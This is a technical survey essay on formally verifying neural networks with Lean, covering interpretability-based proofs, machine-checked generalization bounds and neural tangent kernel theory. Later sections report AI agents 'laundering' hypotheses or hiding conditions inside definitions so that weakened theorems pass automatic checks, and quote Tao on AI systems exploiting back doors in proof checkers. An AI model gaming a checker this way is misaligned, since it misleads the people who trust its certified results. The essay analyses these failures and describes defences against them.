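# Formal Proof and Interpretability as Foundations for Correct and Secure AI

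## What it means to prove something about a learned system

Formal verification means proving, with a machine-checked mathematical argument, that a system meets a precisely stated requirement on every input it may receive. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes in software. People wrote those chip designs and programs line by line, so a proof can follow the code. A neural network's behaviour instead comes from a long list of numbers, hundreds of billions of them in the largest networks, which an automatic procedure chooses by working through examples. For about ten years researchers have been asking whether they can prove that such a system meets its requirements, and more recently whether it would help to first work out what the numbers do.

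The programme goes back to July 2016, when three computer scientists wrote a white paper for a workshop on the safety and control of AI. Its second version, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017), starts from the three inputs a verification tool needs, which are a description of the system, a description of its surroundings, and the property to prove. The tool reports whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. An engineer can supply all three inputs for a device driver, but each is hard to supply for a car that steers with the help of a neural network. It may be impossible even to list the variables of a city street at rush hour. There is no formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so the module that tells people from other objects has no obvious specification. The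 three would rather specify the whole car, for instance that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. The network has thousands of tuned numbers that may change as new data arrive, so it is hard to describe simply enough to make a proof manageable. The paper adds two more challenges, building proof engines that can cope with systems of this size and finding design methods that yield a correct system from the start. A 2022 revision kept all five challenges.

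### Specifications, proofs and tests

A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri et al.) explains that it usually consists of preconditions, which define the inputs it covers, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the output. For example, early in 2026 a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a library for compressing files, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, gives back the original. This was proved for every such input, not just tested on some of them (de Moura, *Lean*, lecture slides, 2026). The theorem guarantees only what it states, so a program that copied its data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, without compressing anything.

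Testing means running the system on some inputs and checking the outputs. Dijkstra (1972), in *The Humble Programmer*, granted that this is a very effective way to find bugs but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^1,800,000 forms, and no test set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them is a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for small networks that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 such inputs, about 16.8 million, and four numbers was the longest list they could feasibly check this way.

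A proof covers all the inputs together, so they don't have to be checked one by one. Testing the claim that the square of an odd number is odd would mean squaring 3, 5, 7 and so on forever. A proof can instead write any odd number n as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number, and multiply out to get n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is also twice a whole number plus one. This works for every whole number k, so the claim holds for every odd number.

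Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean are programs that check arguments of this kind and accept a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proofs about code, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI had fully formalized in Lean its AI-found result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

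A small example from de Moura's slides shows how this works. To claim in Lean that 3 is odd is to claim that some whole number k satisfies 3 = 2k + 1. Offering k = 1 proves the theorem, while offering k = 2 produces an error. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a course at MIT, say that Lean suits mathematics done with AI because the kernel has to be trustworthy but the proof and its source do not.

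Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but it cannot check that the statement is the one somebody meant, as The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. A person has to read the statement and decide. The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof because of a bug, since fixed, in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The trusted base is everything we have to assume is right, without proof, for a theorem to hold of the real system.

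### What training produces

A neural network is a mathematical function built from simple steps. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Unit i of a layer multiplies each input x_j by a weight W_ij, adds up the products and a constant b_i, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, b_i + Σ_j W_ij x_j. The results are the inputs to the next layer. All the W's and b's in the network are loosely called its weights, and the full list is usually written θ.

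Training is the search for a good θ. An engineer chooses the architecture (how many layers, and of what kind), the data, and a loss L(θ), a number that is large when the network does badly on the data. The weights start out random. A program then repeats one update a great many times:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and η is a small step size. So each weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Practical training methods add refinements, but nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian or finishing a sentence at any stage. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

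*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and intermediate value during training, and attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. This access is of limited help to someone who wants a proof. Dijkstra advised letting proof and program "grow hand in hand" by first asking what a convincing proof would look like, then writing a program to fit it. Ordinary training has no such step. It updates the weights only to reduce the loss, so anyone who wants a proof about the network has to start from the finished weights.

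### A network that anyone can prove something about

Two units are enough for an example. The bend in this network is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network is

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

so the weights are 1 and −1 on the way in, and 1 and 1 on the way out. The claim is that f(x) is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

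Testing cannot settle the claim, because there are infinitely many numbers between −1 and 1, but we can prove it by examining the network. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero and f(x) = x. If x is negative, the first term is zero and f(x) = −x. So f(x) is |x|, the distance of x from zero, which is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Someone who misses this and bounds each of the two units separately at 1 can conclude only that f(x) is at most 2.

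Understanding made the proof short, and Gross and colleagues propose that the same can hold for networks in general. One can prove that a network's accuracy is at least zero without examining the network at all, but such a guarantee is useless and is usually called vacuous. Checking every input proves the exact accuracy, but the proof is enormously long. Gross and colleagues want what they call compact proofs, which are much shorter than the full check but still informative. They propose to find them by first working out which algorithm the network has learned.

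Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained weights into an algorithm that people can understand. The field has long roots, but Barez and colleagues treat the 2020 "Circuits" research by Chris Olah and colleagues as foundational. That research described networks as recognisable features joined by understandable algorithms. A circuit is a part of a network thought to carry out a particular computation. In the two-unit network, ReLU(−x) is the circuit for negative inputs. Seshia and colleagues hoped for something similar at the start of the verification programme. They wanted learned components to come with explanations of their predictions in a form that verification tools could use.

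An explanation helps a proof only as far as it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network actually computes. "It computes |x|" is perfectly faithful to f. But training rarely ends on round numbers. Suppose it had ended on

g(x) = ReLU(1.02x) + ReLU(−0.97x)

The function g does not compute the absolute value exactly, since g(1) is 1.02. Anyone who plotted it would still describe it as the absolute value, which is accurate enough for most purposes. We can prove the weaker claim that g(x) is at most 1.02, because the explanation accounts for |x| and the part it leaves out adds at most 0.02.

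Researchers commonly test faithfulness by ablation, in which they remove or overwrite the parts of the network that the explanation does not cover and check whether the behaviour persists. A proof must instead assume the worst possible values for those parts, as Gross and colleagues observe. This loosened the bound by 0.02 in the small network, but in a large one the looseness can compound from part to part until the bound is useless. A prover also cannot assume that published circuits are faithful. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), most methods for discovering circuits offer no rigorous guarantee of faithfulness, and even small changes to the input can break it.

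### Three things a proof can be about

"The system is proved correct" can mean quite different things, depending on what the theorem is about.

A theorem about learning in general concerns the training procedure. It might state that a network that fits enough randomly drawn examples will, with high probability, do nearly as well on new examples from the same source. If such a theorem held for the networks people use, it would also cover those not yet trained, and engineers could tell beforehand how much data is enough. Classical learning theory provided such guarantees for simple systems, but deep networks perform better than it can guarantee or explain. Simon and colleagues, though optimistic about theory, concede that it plays little role in day-to-day practice.

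A theorem about one fixed set of weights applies to those weights regardless of how training produced them. The claim about f is an example. Dolcetti and colleagues cite a more serious one, an aircraft collision-avoidance network for which researchers proved some safety rules. Such a theorem gives certainty about the exact function an operator means to use, even on inputs too rare for any test to hit. It no longer applies once the weights change, and it does not carry over to a second network trained with the same recipe because, as Gross and colleagues note, networks with similar training and performance can have significantly different weights.

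Code and hardware need their own theorem because a proof about a network's mathematical function does not cover the machine that runs it. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which the verifier reads a copy of the network exported from the engineer's program to an exchange format, while the deployed system runs on compiled routines for graphics chips. The export can lose part of the program's logic. Most verification methods also reason about real numbers, whereas chips round, and other researchers have used the rounding errors to defeat guarantees that were valid on paper. Even an ordinary mistake, such as a different convention for padding the input, leaves a valid certificate for the wrong computation. A theorem about code and hardware would guarantee that the machine computes exactly the function in the weights file and that no malformed input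 can corrupt its memory.

The Lean version of zlib shows how much that is worth. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how a blogger had an AI agent attack the code over a weekend with tools that bombard a program with odd inputs. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory flaw in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The part that opens archive files, which had not been verified, crashed on a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of content. The runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, could write past the end of a block of memory. The runtime belongs to the trusted base, which the proofs assume is sound.

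None of these theorems implies another, as the network g shows. A theorem about learning could guarantee that 99 training runs in 100 end within 0.05 of |x| on average. The run that produced g would count as a success, since its average error is a little over 0.01. But even if a theorem about the code and hardware also guaranteed that the machine computes g exactly as the file specifies, the machine would return 1.02 for an input of 1, so the statement that the output never exceeds 1 with these weights would still be false. Conversely, the proof about f stays true on a machine that rounds badly or loads the wrong file, but it is of no use there. To be sure that a deployed system follows a rule, an operator needs a theorem about the weights and a theorem about the code, and both must concern the same function.

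### Correctness and security

Here, a system is correct if it does the right thing on the inputs its designers expect, and secure if it still does so when someone picks the worst possible input or tampers with the system. A highly accurate system can still be far from secure. Gross and colleagues trained networks to find the largest of four numbers, and the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average, which leaves wrong answers on roughly 13,000 of the 16.8 million possible inputs. A user who draws inputs at random would get a wrong answer about once every 1,250 tries, but an attacker who has found one of those inputs can get a wrong answer every time.

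With images, the attacker's job is often easier than that. Seshia and colleagues were already worried by experiments in which a change to the input too small for a person to notice made a network misclassify it. This cannot happen if the network is robust, meaning that its classification stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. A theorem about correctness can be about an average over likely inputs, but a theorem about security has to hold for every input its preconditions allow, and those preconditions have to include anything an attacker can send. That may be something no designer had in mind, such as a 156-byte archive with a declared size of exabytes. For language models, the hostile input is a prompt that gets the model to break its safety rules. Dolcetti and colleagues report that the search for these weaknesses has typically relied on experiments rather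 than proofs.

An attacker can tamper with a system without a clever input, by swapping the weights file or exploiting a flaw in the runtime. The theorem about the original weights remains true, but those weights are no longer in use. Proofs are open to the same kind of attack. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs in the checker or change what the theorem appears to mean. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Lean's ordinary check marks are enough for everyday work on honest proofs. For other proofs, the reference recommends building the proof in a sealed environment, comparing its theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and checking it with several independently written kernels. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes, says this care is needed because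 an AI system rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted is very good at finding any back door in the checker.

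## Machine-checked proofs of theorems about learning

Proofs of general theorems about learning combine results from probability, matrix analysis and differential equations, and a reviewer has to check that every condition and constant is still right when one result is used to prove the next. Over the past decade, researchers have been rewriting parts of this theory in proof assistants, which check these steps mechanically. Early work covered small cases. In 2019 Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound in Rocq for models whose weights can take only finitely many values, and in 2021 Tassarotti and colleagues proved in Lean that a program can learn a single cut-off on the number line from examples. More recent work has proved theorems found in graduate textbooks.

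### The gap between training error and test error

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's average error on its training examples and its average error on new examples from the same source. Because the model depends on the training examples, the bound has to hold simultaneously for every model that training could produce.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a bound of this kind. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Toss a coin for each of the n examples and label it +1 or −1 accordingly. Multiply a function's output on each example by the label, average the products, and note the largest size that this average reaches for any function in the class. The Rademacher complexity R is the mean of that number over all coin tosses and all samples. If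 no function in the class takes values larger than b in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function's average over the sample lies within

2R + b √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

of its true average. When the functions give each model's loss on an example, this limits the gap between training error and test error.

The true average is hard to work with, so the proof first compares the sample with a second, imaginary one. Swapping the examples at the same position in the two samples makes no statistical difference, so the proof can attach a random sign to each such pair, which shows that the largest gap is at most 2R on average. Replacing a single example changes the largest gap by at most 2b/n, so by McDiarmid's inequality the gap is rarely far from its mean.

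For linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, Sonoda and colleagues proved that R is at most XW/√n, where X limits the length of the input vectors and W the length of the weight vector. With X = W = 1 and n = 10,000 examples, R is at most 0.01, and the theorem guarantees with 99 percent probability that every predictor's average output is within about 0.05 of its true value. A class flexible enough to match any random labelling has R = 1. If its outputs lie between −1 and 1, the bound exceeds 2 and is vacuous, because two such averages cannot differ by more than 2. Measurements are needed to determine which of these cases a deep network resembles.

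R is hard to calculate directly for most classes of functions, and Dudley's entropy integral bounds it by counting. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within distance u of one of them on the sample. The proof approximates a function by a coarse stand-in, then by one twice as close, and so on. Each correction comes from a finite list, and the corrections get smaller, so their total stays under control. In Lean the theorem is

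R ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2,

where c limits the size of the functions on the sample and ε is any smaller cut-off. It holds for a one-sided version of R that does not ignore the sign of the average. Textbook presentations often pass over the difference, but in Lean the two versions have separate definitions, and moving between them takes a lemma.

Much of the work went into conditions that textbooks treat as routine. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to well-behaved sets, called measurable sets, and the largest of uncountably many random quantities need not be measurable. Because a network with real-valued weights gives uncountably many functions, Sonoda and colleagues first proved the bound for countable classes, then extended it to classes in which some countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every member, as rational weights come close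 to real ones. The extension works only if the functions vary continuously with the weights, and still do so after averaging over the population. These conditions are ordinary, but the team could not find them assembled in the standard texts. Tassarotti and colleagues had found a similar gap in the textbooks when working on their number-line learner, since textbooks assume without proof that the step of picking the best cut-off is measurable.

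A bound over a whole class is also looser because it must cover functions so poor that training would never choose them. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalised the sharper theory, which considers only functions near the best one. The theory needs Gaussian Lipschitz concentration, a result about functions of normally distributed inputs. If the output of f changes by at most L times the distance its inputs move, and the inputs are n independent draws from the standard normal distribution, then the probability that the output lands t or more away from its mean is at most 2 exp(−t²/2L²). For L = 1 and t = 3, this is about 2 percent for any n. The proof took a long chain of lemmas, including an approximation step that textbooks often skip.

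Zhang and colleagues also proved Dudley's theorem for a broad family of random processes, with the constant 12√2 and every condition stated. They found that textbook versions tend to omit integrability conditions or leave the constant unspecified. Their test case was least-squares regression, where the squared prediction error should be of order σ²r/n for n samples, noise of size σ and data that vary in r independent directions.

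### Why very wide networks fit their data

None of these bounds guarantees that training will reach a low error in the first place. For very wide networks there is a theory that does, and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a version of it in Lean from start to finish. The network has one hidden layer of p neurons:

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_j a_j tanh(⟨w_j, x⟩ + b_j)

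Here ⟨w_j, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in w_j and x, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Training changes the a's and w's but not the b's. The neurons start in pairs that are identical except for their output weights, 1 and −1, so each pair cancels and the untrained network outputs zero for every input. The list y contains the labels for the m training inputs, and the residual r lists the network's current error on each. Zhu replaces ordinary training steps with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small.

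The neural tangent kernel K is an m by m table. Its entry for two training inputs is the product, in the sense of ⟨ , ⟩, of the gradients of f at those inputs, so it gives the degree to which a training step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. Under gradient flow the errors follow

dr/dt = −K r

With one training example, K is a single positive number and the error decays exponentially. With m examples, the smallest eigenvalue of K sets the slowest rate at which any pattern of errors can shrink. K depends on the weights, so it changes during training. The theory applies to networks so wide that this change is very small, a regime known as lazy training.

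The proof has four steps.

1. Concentration: at the start K is the average of p/2 independent random tables, one for each pair of neurons. A wide network averages over many of them, so K is probably close to its expected value. The matrix Bernstein inequality limits the probability of a large deviation.
2. Smallest eigenvalue: the theorem assumes that the expected table has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀, a positive number. With enough neurons the deviation is at most λ₀/2, so the smallest eigenvalue of the actual K starts at λ₀/2 or more.
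3. Small movement: each neuron contributes only a little to the output, and during training it moves by at most an amount proportional to √m ‖y‖ / (λ₀√p), where ‖y‖ is the length of the list of labels. The reasoning looks circular. Neurons move little because the error decays fast, the error decays fast because K barely changes, and K barely changes because the neurons move little. Zhu breaks the circle by considering the first moment at which a neuron would pass its limit and proving that no such moment arrives.
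4. Decay: K therefore keeps a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀/4 throughout. The squared error ‖r‖² changes at the rate −2⟨r, Kr⟩, which is at most −(λ₀/2)‖r‖², and this gives exponential decay.

The final theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights. It guarantees that the gradient flow exists, that it is unique, and that ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ₀t/2). With λ₀ = 0.05, for example, the squared error falls to one percent of its starting value by time 184. Zhu lists what the theorem assumes and how restrictive each condition is:

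| Condition | How restrictive it is |
|---|---|
| λ₀ is positive for the given inputs | Standard but not automatic. Numerical estimates lie between 0.048 and 0.066 for 16 inputs of dimension 8 |
| Smooth, bounded activation function with a slope that varies smoothly | Covers tanh, for which Lean has the proof, but excludes ReLU |
| Fixed b's, paired start, squared loss, bounded inputs | Simplifications, most of them standard in this theory |
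| Enough neurons for concentration | About 180 to 270 million for 16 inputs |
| Enough neurons to keep K nearly constant | About 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion for 16 inputs, and 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32 |

The requirement for quadrillions of neurons follows from Zhu's definitions. With 16 inputs, labels of size 1 and λ₀ = 0.05, the last condition holds only if no neuron can move by more than about 0.00006 during training, which is tiny compared with the output weights' starting values of 1 and −1. The limit on movement is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so meeting the condition takes about 4.7 quadrillion neurons. Each neuron has nine trainable numbers, so the network adjusts about 40 quadrillion numbers to fit 16 labels. The required width grows with the fourth power of 1/λ₀, so halving λ₀ multiplies it by sixteen. Zhu concedes that nobody trains networks of this width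 and that lazy training does not describe how practical networks learn features.

Writing the proof in Lean did show that one step was more cautious than necessary. The matrix Bernstein inequality needs an upper limit on the variance of the random tables, and the usual limit treats every table as if it were as large as any of them could be. In Zhu's Lean version, users supply the variance limit separately, which made this excess caution visible. A sharper limit based on the tables' actual covariance has been in the literature for years, and a proof in Lean confirms that it is never larger than the usual one.

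Zhu estimated the difference for 16 inputs of dimension 8, allowing K to deviate by 0.3 with a one percent chance of failure. The usual choice requires 400,108 neurons. The sharper one requires between 7,499 and 11,225 over ten random sets of inputs, which is 36 to 53 times fewer. For 32 inputs of dimension 16, it requires 94 to 121 times fewer. These ratios come from simulation, not from Lean, and apply only to the concentration step. The condition on keeping K constant is more than ten million times as demanding. Zhu has not yet built the sharper choice into the final theorem.

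### What a proof checker lets through

Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and it flags the placeholder "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Neither check reports a theorem's hypotheses, because they are part of its statement. For example, Lean accepts the theorem "if every odd number is prime, then 9 is prime". Someone who cannot prove the hard part of an argument can therefore assume it as a hypothesis, and the proof will still pass Lean's automatic checks.

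Zhu's own theorem went through this stage. An early version assumed that K's smallest eigenvalue is large enough at the start, that K barely changes, and that the errors follow the equation above, which left little to prove beyond the decay. The version submitted to a conference still assumed the limit on each neuron's movement, and some of the code printed in the paper did not match the code in the repository. Zhu has since proved the limit, and the published paper includes a correction. The earlier versions passed Lean's checks because they were true as conditional statements.

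A theorem can also assume something that the intended network never satisfies. Zhu's repository contains a theorem that a wide network stays close to its linear approximation, with an error that shrinks like 1/√p. It assumes that the network's second derivative is at most L/√p for some constant L, and it measures a change in the weights by the largest change in any one neuron. A change of size 1 can therefore move all p neurons by 1 at once. If their weights start at zero and the input has length 1, their contributions to the second derivative add up to 2√p, which grows with the width, so no constant L works for all widths. The assumption does hold when Euclidean length measures the change and the output weights are bounded, and Zhu proved that in Lean. Zhu found the problem with a calculation on paper and no longer relies on the faulty version.

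*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) studies AI coding agents that keep revising their own work. The paper describes its results as machine-checked in Lean with "no axiom and no sorry". One result is a generalisation bound for a committee of agents, but its Lean proof takes a 1998 bound by Schapire and colleagues as a hypothesis, so Lean checks none of the statistical argument. An appendix discloses this, and the main conclusions do not use the committee bound, but a reader who saw only the description would think that Lean had checked the whole proof.

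They also point out that Lean cannot check whether their assumptions fit real agents. One such assumption is that rewriting an agent's tools can widen the range of edits it can reach. But the formalisation did turn up a counterexample to their conjecture that choosing the best of several agents' answers could beat the best single agent. In the counterexample, two agents each reach one answer, and the two answers are equally good.

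A formal theorem's conclusion can also be too weak. The regression theorem of Zhang and colleagues is meant to establish that constants C₁ and C₂ exist such that the squared error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r). The Lean statement printed in the paper introduces these constants only after fixing the sample size, the data and the estimator. Read literally, this allows C₁ to depend on n, and a large enough C₁ makes the statement true of any estimator, however bad. The proof they outline uses bounds with explicit constants, so it could probably be adapted to prove the intended theorem with little change. But Lean certifies only the statement it is given, and this one does not establish the σ²r/n rate.

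AI systems make the problem worse, because an agent that gets stuck can add whatever assumptions it needs to the theorem. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, call this hypothesis laundering. They found it while using a team of AI agents to formalise parts of a standard textbook, van der Vaart's *Asymptotic Statistics*. One theorem in the book limits how accurate any estimator can be on large samples, for any "bowl-shaped" measure of loss. The agents proposed four extra assumptions, including that the loss must grow without limit as the error grows. A loss that is always zero is bowl-shaped but breaks that assumption, so the new theorem was weaker than the book's, even though it compiled and contained no "sorry".

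The same thing can happen inside a definition, which Wei and colleagues call definition drift. In a second theorem, two unsupported conditions had ended up in the statement. A later attempt moved them into the definitions of terms the statement uses. The statement itself no longer showed the conditions, and all the automatic checks passed.

Their remedy is a separate auditor agent that has to check every hypothesis against the textbook. A hypothesis can stay if the book states it, if the book implies it (a "covariance matrix" exists only if the variances are finite), or if Lean needs it to express the mathematics. The system removes any other hypothesis unless there is evidence that the theorem needs it and a person signs off. In both cases, the agents had to find a different proof after the audit, and the released theorems don't include the extra conditions. However, only two of the auditor's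 seven checks are purely mechanical. The others depend partly or wholly on an AI system's reading of the book, so the audit is much less certain than the proofs.

Sometimes a textbook's statement of a theorem omits assumptions that its proof uses. Van der Vaart's theorem is stated for any sequence of estimators and any bowl-shaped loss, but the proof begins by explicitly adding one assumption about the estimators and one about the loss. The Lean theorem includes both. Anyone who cites the textbook theorem as stated is therefore claiming more than the printed proof covers. The problems these projects found in published theory were mostly missing conditions like these, not false conclusions.

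### AI-written proofs

Sonoda and colleagues spent more than two years on their formalisation and wrote most of the proofs by hand. At first, language models tended to write code for an older version of Lean. From mid-2025 they could handle tedious jobs such as converting between number types, but could not reliably construct a full proof.

AI4SLT came out less than a year after the first version of that work. Zhang and colleagues used Anthropic's coding agent with Opus 4.5 to produce about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs and the agent filled them in. Loose instructions failed about 70 percent of the time. First-attempt failures fell to about 15 percent when the agent was given a task file with the exact statement, the lemmas to use, a step-by-step plan and firm limits on what it could change. By their count, the AI proved about 15 percent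 of the statements alone and 30 percent from a sketch. Another 40 percent needed a full proof in ordinary language, and a person had to step in for the last 15 percent.

One step in the proof of Gaussian concentration shows what that help involved. The first plan called for "a Fatou-type argument", which uses Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of integrals. The version in Lean's library requires a quantity that is never negative, but t ln t is negative between 0 and 1. The agent failed with the first three plans. The fourth was to shift the quantity first, and the agent succeeded at once.

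More worryingly, three target statements were false. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve, but the curve could rise above the rectangle. The agent kept reporting a gap and proposing larger and larger rewrites. It missed the mistakes in several rounds of its own review, and they were exposed only when a person constructed counterexamples. A false statement resists proof if its hypotheses are fair, so Zhang and colleagues advise rechecking the statement when a gap persists.

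By 2026 people could hand more of the work to AI. A manager agent and seven kinds of specialist agent wrote Wei and colleagues' library of about 80,700 lines. For *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) chose the theorems and had models from Anthropic and OpenAI write and review the Lean code. They studied the tree tensor network, a simplified model of deep learning that combines its inputs through a tree of multiplications. They proved that if some setting of the weights fits the target exactly, then every local minimum of the loss that meets a minimum-norm condition is also a global minimum. Formalizing the work in Lean exposed one gap in the written proof. When the target is zero everywhere, a step that shrinks the network to fit the target would have left links of size zero, which the definition does not allow. The paper now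 treats this case separately.

Furman and colleagues argue that papers on simplified models should routinely come with Lean proofs where existing libraries make it practical. They say that such results are self-contained, and that once several papers share definitions, readers can compare their assumptions directly and build on lemmas that Lean has already checked. This is still hard for some results, and they left out a related one about paths to lower loss because it depends on algebraic geometry beyond the scope of their project.

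To guard against altered statements, they kept a separate copy of each theorem and used a program, Comparator, to check that the AI-written proofs establish exactly that theorem and use only permitted axioms. They compared the two statements and their underlying definitions with the paper themselves, but did not read the generated proofs line by line. The Lean code defines the network by a single large sum, and the argument that this sum equals the paper's tree of multiplications has not been formalized in Lean.

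## How well the theorems describe networks in use

A bound based on Rademacher complexity is informative only if the networks it covers cannot fit pure noise. For *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and trained standard image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. Their Rademacher complexity is therefore close to its maximum, and the bound, though true, is vacuous. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels classified most new photographs correctly, and the bound doesn't explain why.

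### Counting the bits in a model

Another bound depends on how briefly someone can describe the model. Before seeing any data, we fix a code that turns strings of bits into models, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. Suppose training returns a model with a k-bit codeword, and the n training examples are independent draws from one source. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

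The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the true error of one model chosen in advance exceeds its training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Like the Rademacher bound, this bound must hold for every model that training might choose, so we divide the permitted failure probability δ among the models, giving δ/2^k to each model with a k-bit codeword. These shares add up to at most δ by Kraft's inequality. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/2^k and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

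The training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 images. With δ = 0.05 and a million 32-bit weights, k is 32 million and the square root is about 13.6. The bound is therefore vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1. A 10,000-bit description of the same network would lower the bound on the excess to about 0.24. The bound is informative only for descriptions shorter than about 173,000 bits, or roughly a sixth of a bit per weight. Limiting the excess to 0.05 takes a description of about 430 bits, enough to store 54 letters.

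So a shorter description gives a better guarantee. The number of weights doesn't matter in itself, and neither does the training method.

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which is related to the theorem above but applies to networks that draw new weights from a probability distribution at each use. It replaces k ln 2 with the KL divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from one fixed in advance. If a network still works when its weights change slightly, they don't have to be specified precisely, and the divergence can be smaller. Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution with the best bound. For a network that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, they proved an error of at most about 16 percent, compared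 with a measured error of about 3 percent. As *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out, bounds of this type cover only the randomised network, not the one with fixed weights.

*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives reason to doubt that a better proof could cover the original network. Uniform convergence means that training error and true error are close for every model in a class at once. The paper shows that, in some cases, any uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous even for the most favourable class, which contains only the models that training produces from typical data.

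In the simplest case, each example has a weak signal that indicates its class, plus random noise in very many other dimensions. Training produces a classifier that uses the signal but also memorises the noise in its training examples. This does little harm on new examples, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. Reversing the noise in every training example, while leaving the signal alone, gives an equally typical sample, because noise is as likely to point one way as the other. But the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. If the signal adds 1 to the score for the right class and the memorised noise adds 3, the reversal takes the score from 4 to −2. The classifier's true error is close to zero and its error on this typical sample is 100 percent, so a bound that covers both must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

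Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network. They also found that, on MNIST, several published bounds based on the size of the weights got worse with more training data while the actual error fell. Their result rules out one method of proof, but it doesn't rule out bounds for a compressed network, which may have lost the memorised noise.

### Bounds for language models

Researchers usually measure a language model's error in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives an error of 15.62 bits, so a useful bound must be lower. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published the first such bounds in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024). They let training adjust only a small set of numbers, which they then rounded and compressed, and guaranteed an error of at most about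 12 bits per token for a model the size of GPT-2 Small. In a second paper that year, Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens instead of whole documents as examples, which makes the number of examples, n, much larger, and extended the bounds to the LLaMA 2 models. However, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* notes that this bound covers copies with weights rounded to two bits, and may not hold for the originals.

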